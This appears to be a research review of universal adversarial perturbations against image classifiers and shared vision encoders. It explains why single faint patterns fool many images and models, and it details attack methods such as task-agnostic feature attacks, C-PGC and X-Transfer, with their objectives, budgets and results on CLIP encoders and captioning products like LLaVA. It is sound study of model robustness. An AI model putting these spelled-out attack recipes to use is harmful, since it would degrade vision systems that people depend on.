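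To test whether this subspace matters, they took a random mixture of its 100 leading directions, scaled it to size 2,000 and added it to images they had not used in the computation. This changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for random noise and 85% for the algorithm's own pattern. They attribute the gap between 38% and 85% to the algorithm's search, which finds a good direction within the subspace rather than a random one.

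A small subspace helps because a random direction in a space of m dimensions has an inner product of roughly 1/√m with any fixed direction in that space. Moving one unit towards a boundary along a random direction therefore requires travelling about √m units. That distance is 10 units with 100 dimensions and almost 390 with the 150,000 pixel values of an ImageNet photograph.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that if the decision boundary is flat near each image and its normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a single perturbation of size proportional to √m changes the predicted labels of most images. For a linear classifier with L labels, m is only L − 1. In deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of labels, and the theorem's size bound is then much larger than the perturbations that work in practice.

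The flat model is also limited because its theorem guarantees only that either adding or subtracting the pattern will change an image's label. With two equally common classes and a linear boundary, any fixed pattern pushes half of the images away from the boundary, so it can change the labels of only the other half.

Curvature removes this limit. Suppose an image lies one unit from the boundary, and the region with its label fits inside a circle of radius R that touches the boundary at the nearest point. A step at right angles to r(x) would never cross a flat boundary, but it leaves the circle after √(2R − 1) units. For R = 50, that is about 10 units, whether the step goes left or right. In their second theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that small universal perturbations exist whenever the boundary curves around many images in the same directions. Stronger curvature allows a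 smaller perturbation.

They tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They computed the directions of greatest average curvature from 100 training images and drew random vectors from the subspace these directions span. The vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images at a fifth of the size random noise needs. The 2017 algorithm reached a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did clearly worse, so curvature explains more than the flat model on this network.

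The curvature account also explains why one network has many dissimilar universal patterns, since almost any mixture of the curved directions can produce one. It also offers a reason why these patterns transfer between networks. The leading curved directions of LeNet were close to those of another small network, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made a similar observation on ImageNet networks. But they tested the fooling rate of random vectors only on LeNet. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that how easily a boundary can be crossed depends on the distance to it, so a curved boundary is not generally easier to cross than a flat one. In trained networks, however, the curved directions happen to be the vulnerable ones.

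### Fragile features and dominant patterns

The geometric account describes the boundary but does not explain why training produces it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any number computed from an image, and use a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A feature with an average of 0.3 is useful, but if an attacker can lower y·f(x) by 0.5 on every image, the average becomes −0.2 and the feature tends to indicate the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network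 learns to rely on them as readily as on robust features such as the shape of an ear.

To show that the fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a random new label and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier return that label. Nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, but a network trained on it still classified unaltered test images well. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* reports a repeat of the experiment on ten groups of ImageNet classes, with a best accuracy of 74.5%, where guessing would give about 10%. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that began as sceptics also replicated and extended the findings.

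On this account, a perturbation transfers because separately trained networks learn similar fragile features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial perturbation works this way, and they cite a construction by Nakkiran that does not use such features.

Their perturbations were made for single images. When *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* repeated the training experiment with universal perturbations, the best accuracy was 23.2%. Accuracy fell as each perturbation had to work on more images: 74.5% for one image, 57.4% for eight, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. The universal perturbations also transferred less well to a second copy of the same network design and to VGG-16. The paper concludes that they contain some of the generalisable signal that Ilyas and colleagues found, but much less of it. Accuracy may also have fallen partly because,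 when a few fixed patterns mark each label, the new network can learn to recognise those patterns, which never occur in ordinary photographs.

Magnifying the universal patterns revealed fragments of the target class, such as the heads of birds and dogs, and these fragments contributed most to the attack. The patterns also kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas perturbations made for single images fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. Universal patterns therefore look more like faint pictures of objects than hidden statistical cues.

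Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) take this idea furthest in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, where they argue that a universal pattern supplies the dominant features and the photograph acts as noise. As evidence, they run the photograph, the pattern and the sum of the two through VGG-19 separately and compare the logits, the scores the network gives all the labels before it picks one. They measure similarity with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists of logits rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. The input whose logits correlate more strongly with those of the sum contributed more to the output.

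They first checked the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one pair, the photographs' correlations with their sum were 0.88 and 0.19, and the network gave the sum the label of the first photograph. They repeated this with 1,000 pairs, and the network gave 445 of the sums the label of one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, it was the label of the photograph with the higher correlation.

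When Zhang and colleagues added a universal pattern aimed at the label "sea lion" to a photograph, the logits of the sum followed the pattern's logits, and their correlation with the photograph's logits was close to 0. With moderate random noise instead, the correlation with the photograph's logits was 0.91. Unlike the universal pattern, perturbations made for a single image produced a noise-like response from the network when presented alone. When they were added to the photograph, much of its contribution to the logits survived even though the label changed. Universal patterns not aimed at a particular label also dominated less, and most published fooling rates are for these untargeted patterns.

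### Where the explanations conflict

The accounts differ on how much the photograph matters. On the geometric account, a pattern pushes an image across a nearby decision boundary, so the image's starting point matters. If the pattern instead brings its own features, the photograph should matter little, and an attacker could make the pattern with almost any photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making targeted patterns with images unrelated to the training data, and these worked about as well as patterns from leading methods that used the training data. The *FG-UAP* finding that networks give the pattern alone the same label as most perturbed images also supports the second account. Untargeted patterns dominate the photograph less, so the geometric account remains more plausible for them.

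Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, offer a way to reconcile the two accounts. They computed the most strongly curved directions of several networks and moved test images along them. As an image moved further either way along such a direction, the score for one class rose steadily, almost regardless of the image. For example, a deer with faint diamond stripes was classified as a frog, and so were other images with the same stripes. The stripes added roughly the same amount to the score whatever else was in the picture. If that is right, the curved directions are simple features that the network uses to recognise classes, and the two accounts describe the same thing in different terms. Zhang and colleagues agree that universal patterns behave like features of a class, but hold that the features are in the pattern itself and that the explanation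 does not need curvature.

This difference affects how to defend a network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest making networks robust by suppressing the shared curved directions during training. Jetley and colleagues reply that a network cannot lose these directions and keep its full accuracy, because it uses them to classify ordinary images. The theory of Ilyas and colleagues predicts the same loss of accuracy.

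In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how general the fragile features are. They extracted robust and non-robust features from supervised classifiers, which are trained with labels, and then trained new encoders on images containing only one kind of feature. Some of these encoders were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels. These included contrastive encoders, which learn to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture, and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They then put a linear classifier on each trained encoder and divided the classifier's accuracy by that of the same setup trained on normal images.

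| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

These ratios are for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The fragile features were fairly useful for supervised training and almost useless for the other two methods. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to a training method. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers an intermediate position, in which some fragile features are entangled with robust ones and others are artefacts of the dataset. Entangled features could plausibly be useful under several training methods, while artefacts are less likely to be.

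Self-supervised training is a common way to make encoders for many tasks, so these results are directly relevant to shared encoders. They suggest that a perturbation made on an ordinary classifier trained with labelled images may have little effect on a self-supervised encoder. They give no reason to expect the same of a perturbation made on the encoder itself, since all its heads receive features from the same training.

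### How the disturbance grows inside a network

Mopuri and colleagues followed the disturbance from layer to layer, which neither account so far does. They studied patterns made with GD-UAP, whose loss rewards large activations at many layers. In a VGG-16 classifier, they measured how much the pattern changed the features at each layer, relative to the size of the original features. This relative change grew steadily with depth and was larger for patterns made with the help of training images.

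They also measured it at the input to the last layer, which computes the label scores.

| Pattern | Relative change before the last layer | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.62 |
| No data | 0.867 | 45.47 |
| Range prior | 1.142 | 63.08 |
| Training images | 3.169 | 77.77 |

A value of 0.867 means the change was 87% as large as the original features, and with training images it was more than three times as large. The figure for random noise is hard to reconcile with its fooling rate, because a change of less than a thousandth would have to flip one label in twelve. The other three rows are in the expected order, although three patterns on one network is a small sample.

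This kind of growth can happen without any single layer being very unstable. A pattern with every value at the limit of 10 has a p = 2 norm about 8% as large as that of an average ImageNet photograph. If each of the 15 layers with trained weights before VGG-16's last one increased the relative change by between 17% and 18%, the change would grow from 8% to about 87%.

Let f(x) stand for the features of photograph x and δ for the pattern. At the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, Mopuri and colleagues compared the size of the change the pattern causes, f(x + δ) − f(x), with the size of the pattern's own features, f(δ). The two sizes were strongly correlated but not equal, so the pattern's features do not simply add to those of the photograph. GD-UAP relies on that correlation when it strengthens the response to the pattern alone.

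The evidence for the correlation is narrow because the measurements come from successive stages of one optimisation, during which both quantities would tend to rise. They show that the method's indirect objective was working, but not that the correlation holds generally for other patterns.

A network's features for a photograph with the pattern added are not the sum of its features for each alone, because the steps between layers are nonlinear. Many networks replace every negative number with zero. Suppose a photograph gives a unit the value 3 and the pattern gives it −2. The pattern alone produces an output of 0, but adding it to the photograph lowers the output from 3 to 1. If the photograph's value had been −1, the output would have been 0 with or without the pattern. One fixed pattern can therefore shift the features of different images by different amounts.

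### Several heads on one encoder

Write z = f(x) for the encoder's features and gᵢ(z) for the output of task i. The pattern changes the features by

Δz = f(x + δ) − f(x)

and each head then computes gᵢ(z + Δz). On a given image, every head receives the same Δz, and this is what makes the shared encoder different from separate ones.

In the simplest case, each head chooses between two answers by the sign of a linear score, sᵢ = wᵢ·z + bᵢ, where the weights wᵢ set how much each feature counts and bᵢ is a constant. The pattern changes the score by wᵢ·Δz. The answer flips only if this change has the opposite sign to sᵢ and is larger in magnitude than the margin |sᵢ|.

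The same reasoning applies to a head with many labels. The predicted label changes when Δz raises another label's score, relative to the predicted label's, by more than the original gap between the two. The output of a head that returns a distance shifts by wᵢ·Δz. Since this head has no boundary to cross, whether the shift counts as failure depends on how much error the task can tolerate.

For example, suppose the encoder returns two features and an image has z = (2, 1). Task A uses the sign of the first feature and task B uses the sign of the second, so their margins are 2 and 1.

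- A shift of (−2.5, −0.2) gives (−0.5, 0.8). A's answer flips and B's does not.
- A shift of (−2.5, −1.2) gives (−0.5, −0.2), and both answers flip.

The attacker does not need a much longer shift to break both tasks than to break A alone. The shortest shift that reaches A's boundary has length 2, and the shortest that reaches both boundaries has length √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. With k tasks that use unrelated features and have equal margins, the length grows with √k. These lengths are in feature space, but the attacker's budget applies to pixels, and pixel changes within that budget may not be able to produce every shift in the encoder's features.

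The outcome of a universal pattern also varies from image to image. The next table applies the same shift, (−2.5, −1.2), to five invented images. Using the same shift is a simplification, since the features do not simply add.

| Features before | Features after | A flips? | B flips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (−0.5, −0.2) | yes | yes |
| (3, 1) | (0.5, −0.2) | no | yes |
| (2, 3) | (−0.5, 1.8) | yes | no |
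| (4, 2) | (1.5, 0.8) | no | no |
| (−1, −2) | (−3.5, −3.2) | no | no |

Each task has a fooling rate of 40%, but both fail together on only 20% of the images. The joint rate can't be calculated from the separate rates, so a study of joint failure has to check both tasks on each image. For example, if a pattern flips 70% of task A's answers and 60% of task B's, both could flip on anywhere from 30% to 60% of the images.

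The geometric account also applies when tasks share an encoder. A small pattern δ changes the features by approximately Δz = J(x)δ, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each pixel on each feature. The pixel direction that changes head i's score fastest is then J(x)ᵀwᵢ, where wᵢ is that head's weight vector and J(x) is the same for every head. If the encoder responds strongly to only a few pixel directions, the shortest way across each task's decision boundary will tend to lie along those directions, and a pattern made of them can affect every head. A head's score stays the same if its weights make the feature changes cancel out exactly.

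The feature account leads to a similar conclusion, because reversing a fragile feature that two tasks rely on hurts both. A pattern that completely swamped the photograph would leave every head with little usable information. The near-zero correlations that Zhang and colleagues found do not establish that this happens in shared encoders, because they compared the label scores of a single head. The encoder's features could still contain information about distance or outlines that those scores do not reflect.

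### What heads and fine-tuning decide

A shared encoder therefore makes joint failure possible but does not guarantee it. Much depends on whether the heads give weight to the same features. Two tasks that use nearly the same features will often fail together. If a head's weights are orthogonal to Δz, its output does not change, however large Δz is, so the large relative changes in VGG-16 do not by themselves predict that a second head will fail.

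Shifting the shared features by Δz changes a task's linear score by at most the length of its weight vector wᵢ times the length of Δz, so the task is safe on any image where its margin is larger than that product. Doubling both the weights and the margin doesn't make the task safer, because the product doubles too.

The effect on a task also depends on where its head attaches to the encoder. If the relative change in the features grows from layer to layer, a head connected only to the last layer receives the most disturbed features, while one that also uses earlier layers receives some less disturbed ones. Heads for segmentation and depth estimation often contain many layers of their own, which may damp the disturbance or amplify it further, so the linear formula no longer gives the change in their output.

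Fine-tuning, further training for a particular product, can change the encoder. If a developer instead freezes the encoder and trains only the heads, a given image and pattern produce the same disturbance Δz in every product, and only the heads' responses can differ. If the developer fine-tunes only the later layers, the disturbance is identical up to the last frozen layer and may differ after it.

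Fine-tuning the whole encoder for each task produces several encoders that started from the same weights. Each has its own Δz, so a pattern made on the original encoder must transfer to the fine-tuned copies. Small changes to the weights would probably leave most of the disturbance in place, while long training on very different images could remove more of it. The derivation cannot determine how much, because that depends on how much each encoder's response to the pattern has changed.

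## One perturbation tested on many tasks and encoders

The 2018 experiments never tested one pattern on models for two tasks. Later studies have, mostly by attacking an encoder's features without using any task-specific head. The conclusions each study supports depend on what it held fixed. For example, a perturbation that ruins four tasks on one photograph may have no effect on another photograph, and a pattern that disturbs seven encoders may have been tested on only one task.

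Attacks of this kind go back at least to 2023, when Zhou and colleagues published two "downstream-agnostic" attacks. Downstream tasks are the jobs an encoder does after its general training. One of the attacks, AdvCLIP, targeted CLIP, OpenAI's method for training an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures. The attacker in AdvCLIP has the public encoder but not the version that someone else has fine-tuned from it. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) credits AdvCLIP with the first universal perturbation against CLIP encoders. However, AdvCLIP's perturbations lowered classification accuracy by only about 3% on average when Huang and colleagues tested them on nine encoders.

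### Several tasks on one encoder, one image at a time

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks that use a task head with attacks that ignore it. The attacker has the encoder's weights and computes a new perturbation for every image, so the experiments test whether a perturbation affects several tasks, but not whether the same perturbation works on many images.

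Write z for the encoder's features on the original image, z′ for its features on the altered image, and μ for the average features over a set of training images. The attack changes the pixels to make the following quantity as small as possible:

Loss = cos(z′ − μ, z − μ)

The cosine, or normalised inner product, is −1 when two feature vectors point in opposite directions. Subtracting μ matters because some encoders produce feature vectors that all lie on one side of the origin. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 and look almost identical. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

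Pulfer and colleagues allowed a change of at most 8/255 per pixel value and fixed the overall image quality at 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their main target was DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer that returns one list of features for each image patch (the patch tokens) and one for the whole image (the class token). They froze the encoder, trained one head for classification and one for segmentation on Pascal VOC photographs, and attacked two sizes of the encoder. The table gives classification accuracy and mean IoU, both in per cent, after each attack.

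| Attack uses | Small: accuracy | Small: mean IoU | Base: accuracy | Base: mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Both kinds of token | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

The attack on the patch tokens used neither task's head, but it did about as much damage to each task as an attack designed for that task. It left almost no image correctly classified, so nearly every image whose segmentation failed was also misclassified. The result is therefore close to a direct measurement of how often both tasks fail on the same image.

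Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks have limited effect on other tasks. The segmentation attack fits this conclusion, since the classifier still recognised about 40% of the images. But the classification attack lowered the small encoder's segmentation score to 19.8, almost the same as the class-token attack did. A perturbation made for one product can evidently damage another that uses the same encoder.

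Ordinary image processing had much less effect on these heads. Heavy JPEG compression lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%, and turning the picture upside down, the most harmful edit for classification, lowered it to 87.9%.

The same attack worked on tasks quite unlike labelling objects. When the task was to find other photographs of the same building, the precision score on the easy queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6 for DINOv2's small version and from 85.2 to 7.4 for its largest. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions and writes captions, without using its much larger language model. PaliGemma's score on CIDEr, which compares a caption with captions that people wrote, fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Its share of correct answers fell from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions about numbers, but only from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions, where a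 guess is right about half the time.

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) targets a different part of the encoder, the attention step, which sets how much each patch's features draw on every other patch. Its loss multiplies the attention weights of the clean image by those of the altered image and adds up the products. Minimising this sum moves attention away from the patches that originally received most of it. A second term pushes the final features, or embedding, away from the original embedding. This attack is also white-box and also optimises the noise separately for each image.

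The combined attack covered more tasks than the experiments with DINOv2's two heads:

- On ordinary vision transformer classifiers, with a budget of 2/255, it succeeded on 97% to 98% of images without using labels. A standard attack that did use labels succeeded on more than 99%.
- On a DINOv2 segmentation model, with 8/255, mean IoU fell from 0.420 to 0.008. An attack designed for segmentation reached 0.010.
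- On a DINOv2 depth model, with the same budget, the root-mean-square error rose from 0.49 to 1.46, but an attack designed for depth raised it to 2.60.
- On BLIP-2, which writes captions from a CLIP encoder's features, the CIDEr score fell by 94%, again with 8/255.

Depth estimation is the exception, because access to the head made the attack about twice as harmful. The encoder's features therefore do not always give an attacker everything the head would. The two parts of the loss also affected tasks differently. Attacking the embedding alone worked better against classification and retrieval, while attacking attention worked better against captioning, depth and segmentation. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the second group's reliance on spatial relations between parts of the picture. On the small depth model the difference was slight (1.50 against 1.44), so this explanation rests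 mainly on the other results. They also measured depth and segmentation on different photographs, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often both failed on the same image.

### When the encoder changes

The algebra of shared features does not determine how much of a disturbance survives fine-tuning. Pulfer and colleagues made perturbations using three public encoders and tested them on versions of those encoders fine-tuned for ImageNet classification. Some versions used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In others, fine-tuning changed all the weights. The figures are percentage accuracies on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes after the task-agnostic attack.

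| Encoder | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA barely reduced the attack's effect, while full fine-tuning removed most of it. Even if the fully fine-tuned models had been perfect on clean images, the attack would have lowered their accuracy by at most 16 percentage points. A company that downloads an encoder and trains adapters therefore inherits much more of the weakness than one that fine-tunes the whole model, at least against perturbations made for single images.

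Switching to a separately trained encoder weakened the attack even more reliably. Pulfer and colleagues tested all pairings of 18 encoders trained with seven self-supervised methods. Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. It was somewhat more likely between different sizes of the same model family, though it still often failed. Silva and colleagues also found weak transfer with perturbations made on a CLIP vision transformer. The attack's success rate was above 99% on that encoder, but the perturbations prevented retrieval of the right caption for only 2.4% of images on ALBEF, another image-and-text model, and 6.4% on a CLIP encoder built as a convolutional network.

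Pulfer and colleagues also report that resizing or flipping the image weakens their attack. On this evidence, tasks that share an encoder are almost completely exposed to attack, but the attacker needs that encoder or a lightly adapted copy, and must compute a separate perturbation for each image.

### From one image to all images

A perturbation made for one image usually fails on others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on microscope images of tissue in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*. Perturbations made for individual images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 97.37% to zero on those images, but only to 95.00% on other images. A perturbation made for a whole class of tissue lowered accuracy to 29.80% on unseen images of that class. A universal perturbation lowered it to 12.27% on unseen images of all nine classes, where random guessing would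 give about 11%.

The two narrower attacks were optimized to raise the classifier's error on the true label, whereas the universal attack was optimized to lower the cosine similarity between the clean and altered features, much as Pulfer and colleagues did for single images. The budget was 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, twice that of GD-UAP. Random noise within the same limit had almost no effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result.

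Wang and colleagues made the pattern on UNI2-h, one of seven public encoders trained on tissue images, and tested it on all seven. They first trained a linear classifier on each encoder's clean features and kept it fixed during the attack. On Virchow2, whose weights were not used to make the pattern, accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52%, and on Prov-GigaPath it fell from 96.42% to 48.69%. Making the pattern took 900 images and about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Using 100,000 images gave no significant improvement.

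Much of this transfer came from keeping the pattern from overfitting to one encoder. During the optimisation, Wang and colleagues masked random parts of the pattern's input and ignored some of the attention calculations. Without these steps, the pattern did more damage to the encoder it was made on and less to the others. Alternating between several encoders had a similar effect, causing broader damage outside that group but weaker damage to each encoder in it.

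The seven encoders are all vision transformers trained on similar material, which makes transfer easier. Accuracy fell by only about 20% on tumour images from another collection, which covered six tumour types not used to make the pattern. The results are good evidence that one pattern can work across encoders within a specialised field, but they don't yet show that it can work across tasks there, because the study tested only the classification of small image patches. Wang and colleagues expect damage to segmentation, cell counting and whole-slide diagnosis too, but leave those tests to future work.

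### A pattern paired with a changed word

*One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024), presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, did vary the task. Its method, C-PGC, attacks models that match images with text. C-PGC trains a small network, the generator, to turn one fixed piece of random noise into a pattern. The training reverses the way such models learn by pushing the embedding of each altered image away from the image's own captions and pulling it towards the captions that were furthest from the original.

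C-PGC also attacks the text. A second generator produces one replacement word, and the attacker swaps it for the word in the sentence that affects the embedding most. The image pattern has a budget of 12/255. In retrieval, the model has to find the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct matches that become wrong.

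When the attacker had the target's weights, C-PGC caused nearly 90% of matches to fail on average across six models. Patterns and words made on ALBEF caused 62% of caption searches to fail on TCL, 54% on a convolutional CLIP encoder and 45% on BLIP. X-VLM was much more resistant, and patterns and words made on the other five models caused at most 21% of its caption searches to fail.

Results on two other tasks complicate this finding. In visual grounding, a model locates the part of an image that a phrase describes. A pair made on X-VLM lowered ALBEF's accuracy from 58.4% to 37.6%, almost as far as a pair made on ALBEF itself (37.1%). A pair made on ALBEF lowered X-VLM's accuracy from 70.8% to 51.8%. Transfer between two models is thus not symmetrical, and X-VLM was better as a source of patterns than as a target.

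Captioning gives the cleaner test of the image pattern because the model receives only a picture, with no text for an attack to change. BLIP's CIDEr score fell from 133.3 to 62.5 with a pattern made on BLIP, and to about 90 with patterns made on ALBEF or TCL. The transferred patterns lowered the score by roughly a third, compared with just over half in the white-box case.

For retrieval, it is unclear how much of the damage came from the changed word. Fang and colleagues report that C-PGC's success rates on unseen models exceeded those of ETU, which perturbs only the image, by an average of 17.76 points on one dataset. Huang and colleagues later applied both methods' patterns to images alone and tested them on nine CLIP encoders. With the best version of each method, classification accuracy fell by an average of 51.6% for C-PGC and 49.8% for ETU. The two comparisons used different models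 and tasks, but the similar losses in the second suggest that much of C-PGC's lead in the first came from the text.

Universal patterns also need a larger budget than perturbations made for single images. C-PGC lost most of its strength at 4/255. Silva and colleagues' per-image attack spoiled 99.8% of caption searches on one CLIP encoder at 2/255. The universal attacks they list for comparison reached 94% to 96% at 12/255.

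### X-Transfer and its pools of encoders

Huang and colleagues have run the widest test of a single universal pattern so far. They tested each pattern on nine CLIP encoders and on four products that combine an image encoder with a language model, without using any of their weights. Their method, X-Transfer, uses a large collection of other CLIP encoders as surrogates.

The objective needs no labels, captions or task. For surrogate encoders f₁ to f_k and images x, the attack looks for the pattern δ that minimises

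average over x and i of sim( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 12/255

where sim measures how alike two embeddings are. Averaging the similarities, instead of the embeddings themselves, allows the attack to combine encoders whose embeddings have different lengths. The images come from ImageNet, and replacing them with another photograph collection lowered the average success rate only from 69.2% to 65.4%.

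Using every surrogate at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer chooses a few each time. It draws 4 from a pool of 16, 8 from a pool of 32, or 16 from a pool of 64. Each encoder has a score:

scoreᵢ = Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

Rᵢ is a running average of the similarity on encoder i, nᵢ is the number of times the method has chosen that encoder, and n is the total number of choices so far. A high Rᵢ means the pattern has not yet fooled the encoder. The second term favours encoders that the method has rarely tried. After 100 choices, an encoder with R = 0.3 that has been chosen 40 times scores 0.78, while one with R = 0.2 that has been chosen 10 times scores 1.16, so the method chooses the second one first. The method then adjusts the pattern to lower the average similarity across the encoders with the highest scores, and clips the pattern to the budget.

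Most of the improvement came from having 16 different encoders to draw on, although Huang and colleagues regard this scoring as the main driver of the method's success. In their comparison, a pattern made on a single encoder reached a success rate of 48.4%. Choosing encoders at random from a pool of 16 gave an average of 66.9%, and choosing them by score gave 69.2%.

### How X-Transfer scores success

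The attack success rate here is a relative loss of performance:

success rate = (clean score − score under attack) / clean score

The success rate is the relative drop in a task's score, so if accuracy falls from 60% to 24%, the success rate is 60%. The same formula applies to CIDEr for captions and to the share of correct answers for questions. This allows several tasks to appear in one table, but the rate is not the share of images that failed, and 40% on captions is not equivalent to 40% on answers.

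The highest success rate the formula allows also depends on the number of labels in the task. With ten labels, as in CIFAR-10, an encoder that has lost all information about the image is still right about one time in ten. If its clean accuracy was 90%, the success rate cannot go much above 89%. The 87.6% that X-Transfer reached on CIFAR-10 may therefore be close to complete failure. With ImageNet's thousand labels, the limit is near 100%.

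### Classification and retrieval

The comparison includes two versions of GD-UAP, one made on an ImageNet classifier and one on a segmentation network, and Meta-UAP, which combines three ImageNet classifiers. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the nine CLIP encoders. To classify an image, each encoder compares the image's embedding with those of sentences such as "an image of a dog" and picks the closest, without any training on the dataset. The last two columns cover searches for a caption and for a picture.

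| Method | Pattern made on | Traffic signs | ImageNet | Mean of 8 datasets | Caption search | Picture search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | Segmentation network | 61.1 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 26.5 | 18.1 |
| GD-UAP | ImageNet classifier | 66.2 | 24.3 | 40.7 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| Meta-UAP | Three ImageNet classifiers | 73.5 | 30.9 | 50.8 | 42.5 | 34.1 |
| C-PGC | One CLIP encoder | 70.2 | 40.4 | 51.6 | 43.8 | 35.7 |
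| X-Transfer | One CLIP encoder | 72.3 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| X-Transfer | Pool of 16 | 89.3 | 56.0 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| X-Transfer | Pool of 32 | 88.6 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| X-Transfer | Pool of 64 | 89.4 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 71.8 | 65.8 |

The first row reports the experiment that Mopuri and colleagues left out. A pattern made on a segmentation network lowered the accuracy of unrelated encoders at classification and retrieval, so it transferred across both encoders and tasks. The transfer was weak on ImageNet, where accuracy fell by about a sixth from its clean level.

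GD-UAP may look somewhat worse here than it should. Both patterns come from networks built on ResNet-152, the design on which the 2018 method did worst at classification. Mopuri and colleagues also published their patterns with a limit of 10/255, and Huang and colleagues took patterns or code from each method's public release, so some older patterns may have had a limit below 12/255. Neither point could plausibly explain the whole gap between 24% and 63% on ImageNet.

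Meta-UAP used three ordinary classifiers to make a pattern that hurt CLIP encoders about as much as X-Transfer's pattern from a single CLIP encoder. In the dispute over fragile features, Li and colleagues' experiments had suggested that a pattern made on classifiers trained with labels would have little effect on encoders trained differently. Universal patterns may therefore depend less on fragile features than single-image perturbations do, as *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* also found.

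Huang and colleagues' main comparison has no random-noise baseline. AdvCLIP reduced accuracy by only about 3% on average, which makes it unlikely that just any faint pattern would cause losses of 40% or more, but this is a poor substitute for testing noise with the same perturbation budget. The high rates on small images also call for some caution, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and the encoder works on an enlarged version with little fine detail to interfere with the pattern. GD-UAP's classifier pattern reduced the encoders' accuracy by 57.9% on CIFAR-10 and by 18.7% on STL10, which also has ten classes but uses larger photographs.

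The benefit of adding surrogates levels off. Going from 16 to 32 raised the ImageNet rate by nearly seven points, but going from 32 to 64 raised it by less than one. The surrogates' architecture also matters. Patterns made on convolutional CLIP encoders did poorly against vision transformers, while patterns made on vision transformers also worked on convolutional encoders.

When an OpenAI encoder classified photographs with the pattern added, its errors concentrated on a few labels, as in the earlier work on dominant labels. It labelled 99.2% of the CIFAR-100 pictures as a ray and 76.0% of the traffic signs as a warning of ice. On ImageNet, however, its most frequent label, "jay", covered only 18.0% of pictures. The pattern looks like a group of buildings to people, but on datasets of food and places the encoder's labels tended towards cheese.

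### Captioning and question answering

The four products feed an encoder's features to a language model, which writes a caption or answers a question. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same OpenAI image encoder, while MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 share a larger one from the EVA-CLIP family. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate of GD-UAP's better pattern and the second is that of X-Transfer with 64 surrogates. COCO and Flickr30K test captioning. OK-VQA contains questions that require general knowledge, and VizWiz contains photographs and questions from blind people.

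| Product | COCO | Flickr30K | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | 10.5 / 53.3 | 11.1 / 46.8 | 8.8 / 28.3 | 8.3 / 41.7 |
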